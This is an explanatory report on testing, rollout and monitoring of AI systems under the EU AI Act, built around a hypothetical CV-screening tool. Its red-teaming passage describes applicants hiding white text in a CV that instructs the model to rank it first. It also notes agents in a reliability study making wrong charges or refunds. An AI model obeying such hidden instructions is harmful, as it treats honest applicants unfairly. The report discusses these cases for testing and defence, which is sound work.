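# Pre-release testing, staged rollout and post-market monitoring of AI systems, and what the EU AI Act requires

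## Reliability, the three practices and the scope of the AI Act

Developers of AI systems have three main ways to find failures before they reach many people. They can test a system before release (pre-release testing), release it to a small group first (staged rollout), and monitor it once people use it (called post-market monitoring in European law). All three practices are older than AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, turns parts of them into legal duties for companies that supply certain AI systems in the EU. Most of the duties for high-risk systems have not started, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

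### What reliability means

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions and over a stated period or number of uses. The definition comes from engineering, where people apply it to pumps and aircraft parts. A figure like "99.9% reliable" means little without a definition of success, the conditions of use and the number of uses it covers.

As a hypothetical example, a software company sells a CV-screening system to employers in several EU countries. The system scores each application against the job description and ranks the applicants for a recruiter, who mostly looks at the top of the list. It handles 100,000 applications a day.

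Suppose the system scores 99.9% of applications correctly and its errors are independent. If r is the probability of scoring one application correctly, the probability of scoring n in a row correctly is r^n. For 1,000 applications that is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a full day's 100,000 applications it is practically zero, and the company should expect around 100 wrong scores a day. To have a 95% chance of a day without errors, the system would need an error rate of about one in two million. Real errors are rarely independent, though. A system that misreads one CV with an odd layout will probably misread the next one like it, so errors tend to cluster, and a particular employer may see few on most days and then many on one day.

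People often use "reliable" loosely to mean accurate, robust or safe. Average accuracy is the share of cases in a whole set that a system gets right. It can hide a condition under which the system always fails. If 2% of applicants send a two-column CV and the system misreads every one, average accuracy can still be 98%, while reliability for two-column CVs is zero. Robustness means that performance holds up when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The CV system isn't robust if it scores the same CV differently as a PDF and as a Word file.

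Safety is about harm, so a reliable system can still be unsafe. If the company designs the system to mark down gaps in employment, and it does so every time, it is reliable by the definition above, but it also pushes parents who took leave down the list. A system that often fails but hands every doubtful case to a person can be unreliable and still fairly safe.

Reliability is defined "under stated conditions", and much of the difficulty is that those conditions may not match the ones in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The company might test on Dutch and German applications and then sell to employers in Portugal. A shift can also happen when the company changes nothing, for example if applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots and phrases that used to mark out a strong candidate now appear in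 everybody's. The old reliability figure was correct for the conditions tested, but those conditions no longer apply.

In the AI Act, the conditions a system is meant for are part of its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, advises readers to look for the intended purpose in the instructions, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation. A carelessly written brochure can therefore widen what a company is responsible for. If a brochure advertises ranking in any EU language, Portuguese CVs fall within the intended purpose whether or not anyone tested them. An employer who uses the same tool to choose staff for redundancy has probably gone outside that purpose. Conditions can also shift within the intended purpose, as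 with the chatbot-written CVs, so staying within it doesn't guarantee that the tested conditions still hold.

### The three practices and where they come from

Pre-release testing means measuring a system's behaviour against criteria set in advance, before the system reaches users. The company can then find and fix failures before they cause harm, such as an applicant losing a job.

Staged rollout means giving a new system or version to a small group first, and to more users only if it meets set conditions. This limits how many people are exposed to a failure. The CV company could start with one employer who receives 1,000 applications a day. A failure that takes three days to notice would then affect 3,000 applications, compared with 300,000 at full volume.

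Post-market monitoring is the provider's collection and review of experience from use, in order to find out when correction is needed. The aim is to learn from failures that people have already encountered. A failure that occurs once in a million applications would escape most tests the company could afford, but at 100,000 applications a day it occurs about once every ten days. It may still go unnoticed, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

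Medicine developed testing and monitoring together, largely after the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in dozens of countries gave the sedative to pregnant women around 1960, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. In 1962 the US Congress began to require proof from controlled trials that a drug works, and in 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects of drugs already on sale. Drug trials also use an early form of staging, starting with a few dozen volunteers, then moving to some hundreds of patients and often to thousands.

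The AI Act closely follows the model of EU product law. Since the 1980s, EU lawmakers have tended to write broad essential requirements for a product and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. The manufacturer checks the product against the requirements before sale, sometimes with an outside body, and then attaches the CE mark. Later laws, such as the 2017 regulation on medical devices, added detailed duties to monitor products after sale. The AI Act took its vocabulary from this model, along with a dependence on standards that turned out not to be ready.

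Staged rollout in its modern form comes from software. Companies long gave "beta" versions to volunteers, and web firms later began sending each new version to a small share of users first. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. It works well for software because a company can often withdraw a bad version in minutes, which is impossible with a pill that a patient has already swallowed.

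### Who bears duties under the Act

The two most important roles under the Act are provider and deployer. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The applicants, who bear most of the harm if the ranking goes wrong, are neither. The Act covers providers who supply the EU market wherever they are established, so the company could be based outside Europe and still be covered, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

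A company can go from deployer to provider depending on how it uses an AI product. Lawyers at CMS give a recruiting example built on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If a recruiter uses it to translate or summarise CVs and then judges the candidates personally, the employer is only a deployer. If the recruiting team uses the same product family to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

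The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption looks easy to use, so an employer who builds on a general assistant would do well to check for such a clause first.

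### The two tracks

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so it sets separate testing and monitoring requirements for systems and models.

The first covers high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are, or form a safety component of, a product under the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, where that product needs an outside conformity check. Others are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, in areas including education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples. An exception covers systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task without significant risk. According to CMS, the Commission's draft guidelines apply it to tools that only extract information from CVs and file it in a searchable database.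 The invented system scores and ranks people, so it is well outside the exception.

The second track covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to belong in this track once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report incidents, and can use the voluntary July 2025 Code of Practice to show compliance.

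Both tracks can apply to one product. If the CV company builds its ranking on a large model licensed from an AI laboratory, the laboratory is responsible for the model and the CV company for the screening system. The Commission's AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the screening system. If the laboratory had built both, the AI Office would generally supervise both, except in certain sectors, which stay with national authorities.

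### The dates, and the dispute over the delay

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III would have started. It moved the start date of those requirements and left most other dates unchanged. The table's dates for older models and large IT systems come from the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The date when enforcement starts comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

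| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date; enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |
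| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the large EU IT systems in Annex X |

So at the end of 2026 the model track is live and the high-risk track is mostly waiting.

In the recitals, lawmakers attributed the delay to missing standards, missing guidance and national authorities that did not yet exist, and argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The standards were indeed late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

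The Commission was responsible for some of the delay. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the draft guidelines appeared in May. Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026) blames mainly the Omnibus proposal. If that is right, the plan to postpone the rules helped to produce one of the gaps that was then used to justify postponing them.

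One objection to delaying the high-risk rules is that the people they are meant to protect have to wait longer for them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes the deal that Parliament and Council struck in May 2026 as the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. The Annex III rules are delayed by 16 months, during which the hypothetical CV system would process nearly 49 million applications. Data protection and equality law still apply to those applications, but the European Commission says existing law is insufficient for the problems AI can bring, and gives unfair treatment in hiring as an example.

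The Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the delayed start of the requirements to the readiness of standards and other support. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland preferred fixed extensions for legal certainty, and the final text has fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the requirements for Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing, unless the EU legislates again.

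### Which older systems are exempt

Article 111(2), as amended, exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless.

The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff date can keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Lawyers at CMS call this "a strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time for scaling and product roll-out. The best argument against the clause is that a company launching in November 2027 escapes requirements that a competitor launching the following January must meet.

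The exemption's value to a software company is less clear. Its wording refers to units and models, which suits machines better than an online service that changes every few weeks. A CV-screening provider that regularly retrains its ranking model could lose the exemption quite soon, depending on what counts as a significant change. The clause also gives a provider that finds a deep flaw in an exempt system a legal reason to patch around it, since a redesign would bring in the full set of duties.

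Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline seems to apply only to systems already on the market, because it appears in the paragraph about those systems, where it removes the permanent exemption that private-sector systems have. On that reading, a screening tool first sold to a public employment service in January 2028 has to comply at once. The law firm Cooley (2026) instead presents the deadline as a postponement from 2026 to 2030 for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but the 2030 date was already in the 2024 Act.

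### Whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The Omnibus made it unclear when these duties begin. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Read literally, they kept the general date of 2 August 2026, the date also given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the postponed Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so the duties would have started more than a year before the rule that determines which providers have them.

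Published readings conflict on when these obligations start. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates incident reporting from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for products in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, has an entry titled *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* that treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to systems in products under Section A of Annex I, and describes the Omnibus as having brought that date forward. This reading has a basis in the text, because the 2024 version of Article 113 delayed the product classification rule "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the new wording drops that phrase. Read literally, the change gave manufacturers a year less to prepare for monitoring, although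 the Omnibus was meant to give them more time.

The Latvian reading is stronger. Until Article 6 applies, no system has the legal classification on which the two duties depend. Article 111(2) also supports this reading. It exempts older systems from the whole Regulation except the prohibitions, and "older" most naturally means from before the postponed dates. For now, therefore, Articles 72 and 73 do not cover any Annex III system on sale, even if those articles are formally in force.

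Two other details suggest that lawmakers expected the duties to start together. They moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and told the Commission to write matching rules into machinery law, including equivalents of Articles 72 and 73, to apply by 2 August 2028 in line with the high-risk rules. They also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be strange if the duty began in August 2026. But a court could give weight to the precise wording of Article 113, whose drafters named the sections they wanted to postpone, even singling out one paragraph of Article 6, and did not include Chapter IX.

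If the CV-screening company first sells its system in January 2028, the exemption for older systems will not apply, and the disputed dates will all have passed. The company will therefore have all the duties of a high-risk provider from the first sale, and it must meet the earliest of them, testing, before that sale.

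## Testing before release and what the AI Act requires of it

Measuring how an AI system behaves is often easier than deciding what it is for, which conditions to test and how many errors of each kind to accept. Those decisions require most of the judgement in testing, and the AI Act leaves most of them to the provider.

### The steps of a test programme

The CV-screening company first states the tool's intended purpose precisely enough to test. For example, "ranks applications for office and technical jobs, in six languages, for a recruiter who reads the top 30" shows which applications to collect and which errors matter, whereas "ranks job applicants" is too vague. The company also lists foreseeable misuse, meaning things customers will predictably do against the instructions. Some recruiters will reject everybody below a certain score without opening their CVs, and some employers will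 run the tool on their own staff before redundancies.

Testers next consider the contexts of use, which vary by language, country, type of job, file layout, applicant group, the recruiter's equipment and the daily workload. Six languages, four common CV layouts and five families of jobs make 120 combinations, and dividing applicants into school leavers, people with career breaks and everyone else makes 360. Nobody tests all 360 properly, partly because each needs a fair number of cases before a pass means much. Testers usually cover every language, layout and group at least once, then add the combinations that are common or where an error would do the most harm.

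Each context needs a metric and a pass mark, and the metric needs a right answer to compare the system's output with. CV screening has no obvious right answer. The company could use employers' past hiring decisions, which are cheap and plentiful, but then a system that copied the employers' prejudices would score well. It could instead ask three recruiters to score each application separately, with the name removed, and take the median. This costs more and still reflects the recruiters' preferences, but it is probably the better choice.

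The test data should come from sites that the developers did not use in development. If the company splits applications from 50 employers at random into development data and test data, nearly every employer will appear in both, and the system can do well just by having learned each employer's job titles and application forms. If the company instead keeps all the applications from ten employers for testing, the result is a better guide to how the system will perform for a new customer.

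To check robustness, testers change the input in ways that should not affect the score, such as converting a CV to another file type, swapping a Polish name for a German one, or moving the education section above the work history. They also make changes that should push the score in a known direction. Adding a required qualification, for example, should never lower it. These tests are cheap because they compare two outputs of the same system and need no panel of recruiters.

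Running the same application several times is a separate test. Software built on a language model can return different scores for the same input. If an application makes the recruiter's top 30 in three runs out of five, whether anyone reads it depends on chance. The company could make the product look stable by storing the first score and reusing it, but two applicants with almost the same CV could still get different treatment.

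Then the company has people try to make the system fail, which is called red-teaming. An applicant can hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first, or paste in the whole job description in a tiny font. Skilled testers find failures like these, which fixed sets of test cases miss. If 12 of 200 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 6% of real applications will cause trouble, because the testers picked the inputs most likely to work. The company should treat each successful attack as a defect to fix or disclose.

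After fixing the faults it found, the company has to test again. It should rerun every test, since a repair for two-column CVs may break the reading of dates elsewhere. Test data also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because after ten rounds of repairs the developers have in effect tuned the system to it. It therefore helps to keep one test set unused until the release decision.

### Consistency in AI agents

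Repeated runs matter most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. A small difference in an early step can change the steps that follow. But agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run of each task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, using two benchmarks. GAIA provided 165 tasks for a general assistant, involving web searches, files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, provided 26 airline tasks in which customers ask for refunds and changed bookings. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found wrong answer keys or unclear instructions in the other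 24. A company that writes its own test set should expect some faulty tasks too, since even a well-known benchmark had this many.

The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data and tools, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. They used all these tests to compute twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often and how badly an agent breaks set rules).

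Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs in which the agent completes the task, and averages the scores over all tasks. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that completes the same 60% of tasks in every run and fails the rest therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores 0.04, although both are 60% accurate. The first is much easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

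An agent that fails all five attempts at a task also scores 1 on this measure, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would still average 0.2, because five attempts sometimes have the same result by chance. More attempts per task would lower that average.

Developers also use two older measures: the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The first measure is useful to a programmer who can pick the best of five answers, and the second to an airline whose agent has five customers to serve.

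Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, including the newest. Over the 24 months of releases, their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many lost accuracy when a request was reworded. Stated confidence was closer to actual success rates in recent models. On GAIA, however, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than in earlier models, and in some of the latest models it was worse. In customer service, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

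The finding that consistency is low is probably better supported than the finding that progress is slow. The study covers two benchmarks with one agent set-up each, and an AI model judged the safety violations. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. Reasoning models are more common among recent releases, so the trend over time may understate how much consistency improved.

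The researchers recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to somebody who checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does. The CV screening system acts as an assistant for the top 30 applications, because a recruiter reads them, but it in effect decides alone on the rest.

### Acceptance criteria for the CV-screening system

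The company could write its criteria as follows. Scores run from 0 to 100, the shortlist is the top 30 applications for a vacancy, and "the panel" is the three recruiters who scored the test applications. The figures are invented.

| What the company tests | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of CVs | Share of applications with every job, date and qualification extracted correctly | At least 99% in each language and each layout |
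| Agreement with the panel | Share of scores within 10 points of the panel's median, at employers not used in development | At least 95% in each language |
| Missed strong applicants | Share of the panel's top fifth that the system ranks in the bottom half | At most 1% in each language |
| Applicant groups | Shortlisting rate among applicants the panel finds suitable: lowest group divided by highest | At least 0.9 for sex, age, disability and ethnic origin |
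| Irrelevant changes | Share of CVs whose score moves by more than 3 points after a change of name, file type or layout | At most 0.5% |
| Repeated runs | Share of applications that land on the same side of the shortlist line in all five runs | At least 99% |
| Unreadable files | Share that the system passes to a recruiter without a score | At least 99.5% |
| Manipulation | Known attacks that reliably lift an application onto the shortlist | None at release |
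| Workload | Applications lost during a week at 150,000 a day | None |

The system has to pass every row separately in each language, so that a good result in German cannot make up for a bad one in Portuguese. If it fails in Portuguese, the company can fix the problem or remove Portuguese from the intended purpose, which means changing the brochure and making the software refuse Portuguese CVs. A line in the instructions alone would not prevent an obvious misuse, since customers with an office in Lisbon would try Portuguese CVs anyway.

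Pass marks that look strict can still allow many errors at 100,000 applications a day. The strongest fifth is 20,000 people, so a pass mark of 1% for missed strong applicants lets the system put 200 of them a day in the bottom half, where hardly any recruiter will look. At 0.1% it would be 20. The criterion for repeated runs allows 1,000 applications a day whose place on the shortlist depends partly on luck. Statistics can show whether the system meets a pass mark, but somebody has to decide how many misplaced applicants are acceptable.

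### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 require

Article 9 makes testing part of a risk management system that the provider must run for as long as the AI system exists. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing should help the provider choose the right measures against risks and ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The provider may test at any time during development but must test before the system goes on the market. The provider may also test with real users, under the separate conditions of Article 60.

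The central rule, Article 9(8), requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. "Prior defined" is the clearer half of the phrase. A company that measures 93% and then decides that 90% was enough has not tested against a threshold set in advance, and the rule forbids this.

The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds". The plainest reading is a pass mark expressed as a rate, such as "at most 1% of strong applicants in the bottom half". A stricter reading would also require the provider to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the true rate is below the mark, which takes far more test cases. The text supports the first reading well enough, and Article 9 does not mention confidence levels or sample sizes. A careful provider would still state both, because a rate measured on 40 CVs is weak evidence of the true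 rate.

Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks under the intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the tests should cover the recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain score. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the tool to choose apprentices. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who decides this, so the provider makes the initial judgment.

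Article 10, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use as far as that purpose requires. Dutch and German applications alone would therefore be inadequate for a product sold in Portugal. The company can combine several data sets to meet these requirements, and it must identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to close them. Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data measure, such as the assumption that past hiring decisions reflect merit.

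To check for bias, the company needs to know who belongs to which group. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but EU data protection law gives stricter protection to special categories such as ethnic origin and disability. The Omnibus replaced the old exception for high-risk providers with a broader one in a new Article 4a. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the old safeguards remain, and providers should be able to use the exception while they prepare for the high-risk rules. One safeguard allows the exception only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. If swapping names on CVs reveals the bias well enough, the company is not allowed to collect applicants' ethnic origin to check for it.

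Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. The provider has to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Article 13, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires the instructions to also cover known circumstances that may change the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups. If a recruitment system is known to be less accurate on scanned CVs, an employer should therefore be able to read that in the instructions. Article 15 also requires resilience against inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as white text hidden in a CV.

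"Consistently" could mean that the same input gives the same output, or that average performance doesn't drift over the years. The words "throughout their lifecycle" in Article 15 suggest the second meaning. Article 9(6) doesn't include them, so it could have either meaning. A provider with only an average accuracy from a single run would struggle to show consistency in either sense. Five runs per application cost little compared with a dispute over consistency.

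### Quality management and documentation

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures that set out which tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, the system must also cover data handling, product modifications and managers' responsibilities. Where harmonised standards are missing or cover only part of the requirements, the provider must document how else it will meet them. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", scale the system to their size, but they must still keep the rigour that compliance requires.

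Annex IV lists what goes into the technical documentation, which has to exist before the product goes on the market. For testing, the list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page is quite demanding:

- the test procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, with an account of why the performance metrics suit this system;
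- the test logs, and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible;
- the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider means the system to be used.

The word "all" seems to cover reports of failed tests as well as the final pass. If so, an inspector could see that the system failed in Portuguese three times and what changed before the fourth attempt. But while the provider must justify its metrics, the list doesn't mention the thresholds by name. They are covered only by the description of the risk management system, which a provider could easily write in little detail.

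Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form that the Commission must draw up. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years and gives it to national authorities when they make a reasoned request. None of these articles requires the provider to publish the test reports, so a rejected applicant who suspects that the system misread their CV cannot look up how often that happened in testing.

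### Who checks the tests

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. Article 43 offers two main routes. Under internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself. Under the other, a notified body examines the provider's work. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

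According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, all systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III go through internal control. Employment is point 4, so the CV company needs no outside approval. It follows the steps in the Act's Annex VI, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the system's design, development and monitoring match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

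Providers of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, such as face recognition, may assess the system themselves instead of using a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body. A missing standard doesn't change the procedure for providers of systems that rank job applicants.

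According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, notified bodies examine the provider's quality management system, which stays under their surveillance afterwards, and the technical documentation. They can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they run their own. Their power to test the system is the main practical difference from internal control, where nobody outside the company needs to run the system before it goes on sale.

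Products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. The Omnibus clarified that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside body merely because a product contains high-risk AI as a safety component. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product, it can keep doing so, provided it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the high-risk requirements. This option is of little use until those standards or specifications exist.

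A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. If the CV system learns from recruiters' choices, the company has a strong reason to describe that learning in advance, including its limits and the tests for each update. Annex IV also requires signed test reports on such planned changes.

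### Where the harmonised standards stand

A harmonised standard would give the company more definite guidance than the word "appropriate". Following one is voluntary, but it brings a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the finished standard against the Act and listed it in the Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

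By early December 2026 only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had come that far. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote it, adopted it in July, and the Commission's listing took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard helps providers organise and document their work under Article 17. It can help the CV company run its test programme in an orderly way, but because it applies to every sector, it doesn't give an acceptable error rate for recruitment. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

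The standards that deal more directly with testing are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which corresponds to Article 9, went out to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage known as the enquiry, in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, entered its enquiry on 7 May, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry, and its publication is planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging, entered its enquiry more than fifteen months late and should be published at the end of May 2027. If it takes three months from adoption to legal effect, as the quality management standard did, it would take effect around September 2027, three months before the Annex III requirements begin.

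The two bodies have already shortened the process. Under the decision in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the enquiry skips the formal vote, and any comments are left for the next version. The bodies call this change exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but first editions will contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

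The delay directly affects biometric providers because their choice of route under Article 43 depends on standards for accuracy, data, risk management and the other requirements in Section 2, while EN 18286 concerns Article 17. Unless more standards or common specifications arrive in time, every biometric provider will need a notified body in December 2027.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

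Testing duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(a) requires them to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, as part of this evaluation.

The Code of Practice supplies the detail for companies that sign it, in a separate chapter available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Each signatory writes a framework that sets risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, and trigger points for lighter evaluations during development, such as after a certain amount of training. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. Before the model goes on the market, the company must also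 complete a full assessment that identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The full evaluations must meet a higher standard than the lighter ones. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires scientific rigour, qualified teams with enough time and computing power, and serious efforts to bring out everything the model can do, since a weak attempt would make a dangerous model look harmless. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, with two exceptions. A signatory can do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are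 acceptable.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim report straight away. So a new model can reach millions of people before the AI Office has the complete evidence. The AI Office also doesn't have to approve the report before release.

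These evaluations cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but not whether the model ranks Portuguese nurses fairly. If the CV company builds on a licensed model, it can't use the laboratory's results in place of its own tests. However, Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to providing the information and technical access that the company needs to comply.

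Some laboratories have begun to give outside evaluators more access than the Code requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in certain categories. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

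The first results show how much those terms matter. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions, which is useful. But outsiders can't check the reasoning for themselves, so they have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic.

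### Who should set the pass marks

For the CV system, one company picks the metrics, pass marks and test data, runs the tests and certifies the result. It has money at stake at every step. It could set the pass mark for missed strong applicants at 5%, and the system would pass comfortably while missing 1,000 strong applicants a day. It could also choose average accuracy as its main metric, which would completely hide how the system performs on two-column CVs.

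The usual reply is that no single threshold fits all uses, which is correct but incomplete. Even within CV screening, the harm done by the same error rate depends on the number of applicants. If 20 people apply for a job, the recruiter will probably read all the applications and a bad ranking does little damage, but if 2,000 apply, hardly anyone ranked below the top 30 gets a second chance. A single threshold in the Act would have been too strict for the small employer or too lax for the large one, and wrong for exam marking and credit scoring as well.

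But this reply explains only why the law contains no number, not why the seller should choose one. The Act does limit the choice somewhat. Thresholds have to suit the intended purpose, and Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a national authority could reject a 5% threshold if competing products achieve 1%. But the authority would first have to ask for the documents, and rejected applicants would find it hard to prompt that request.

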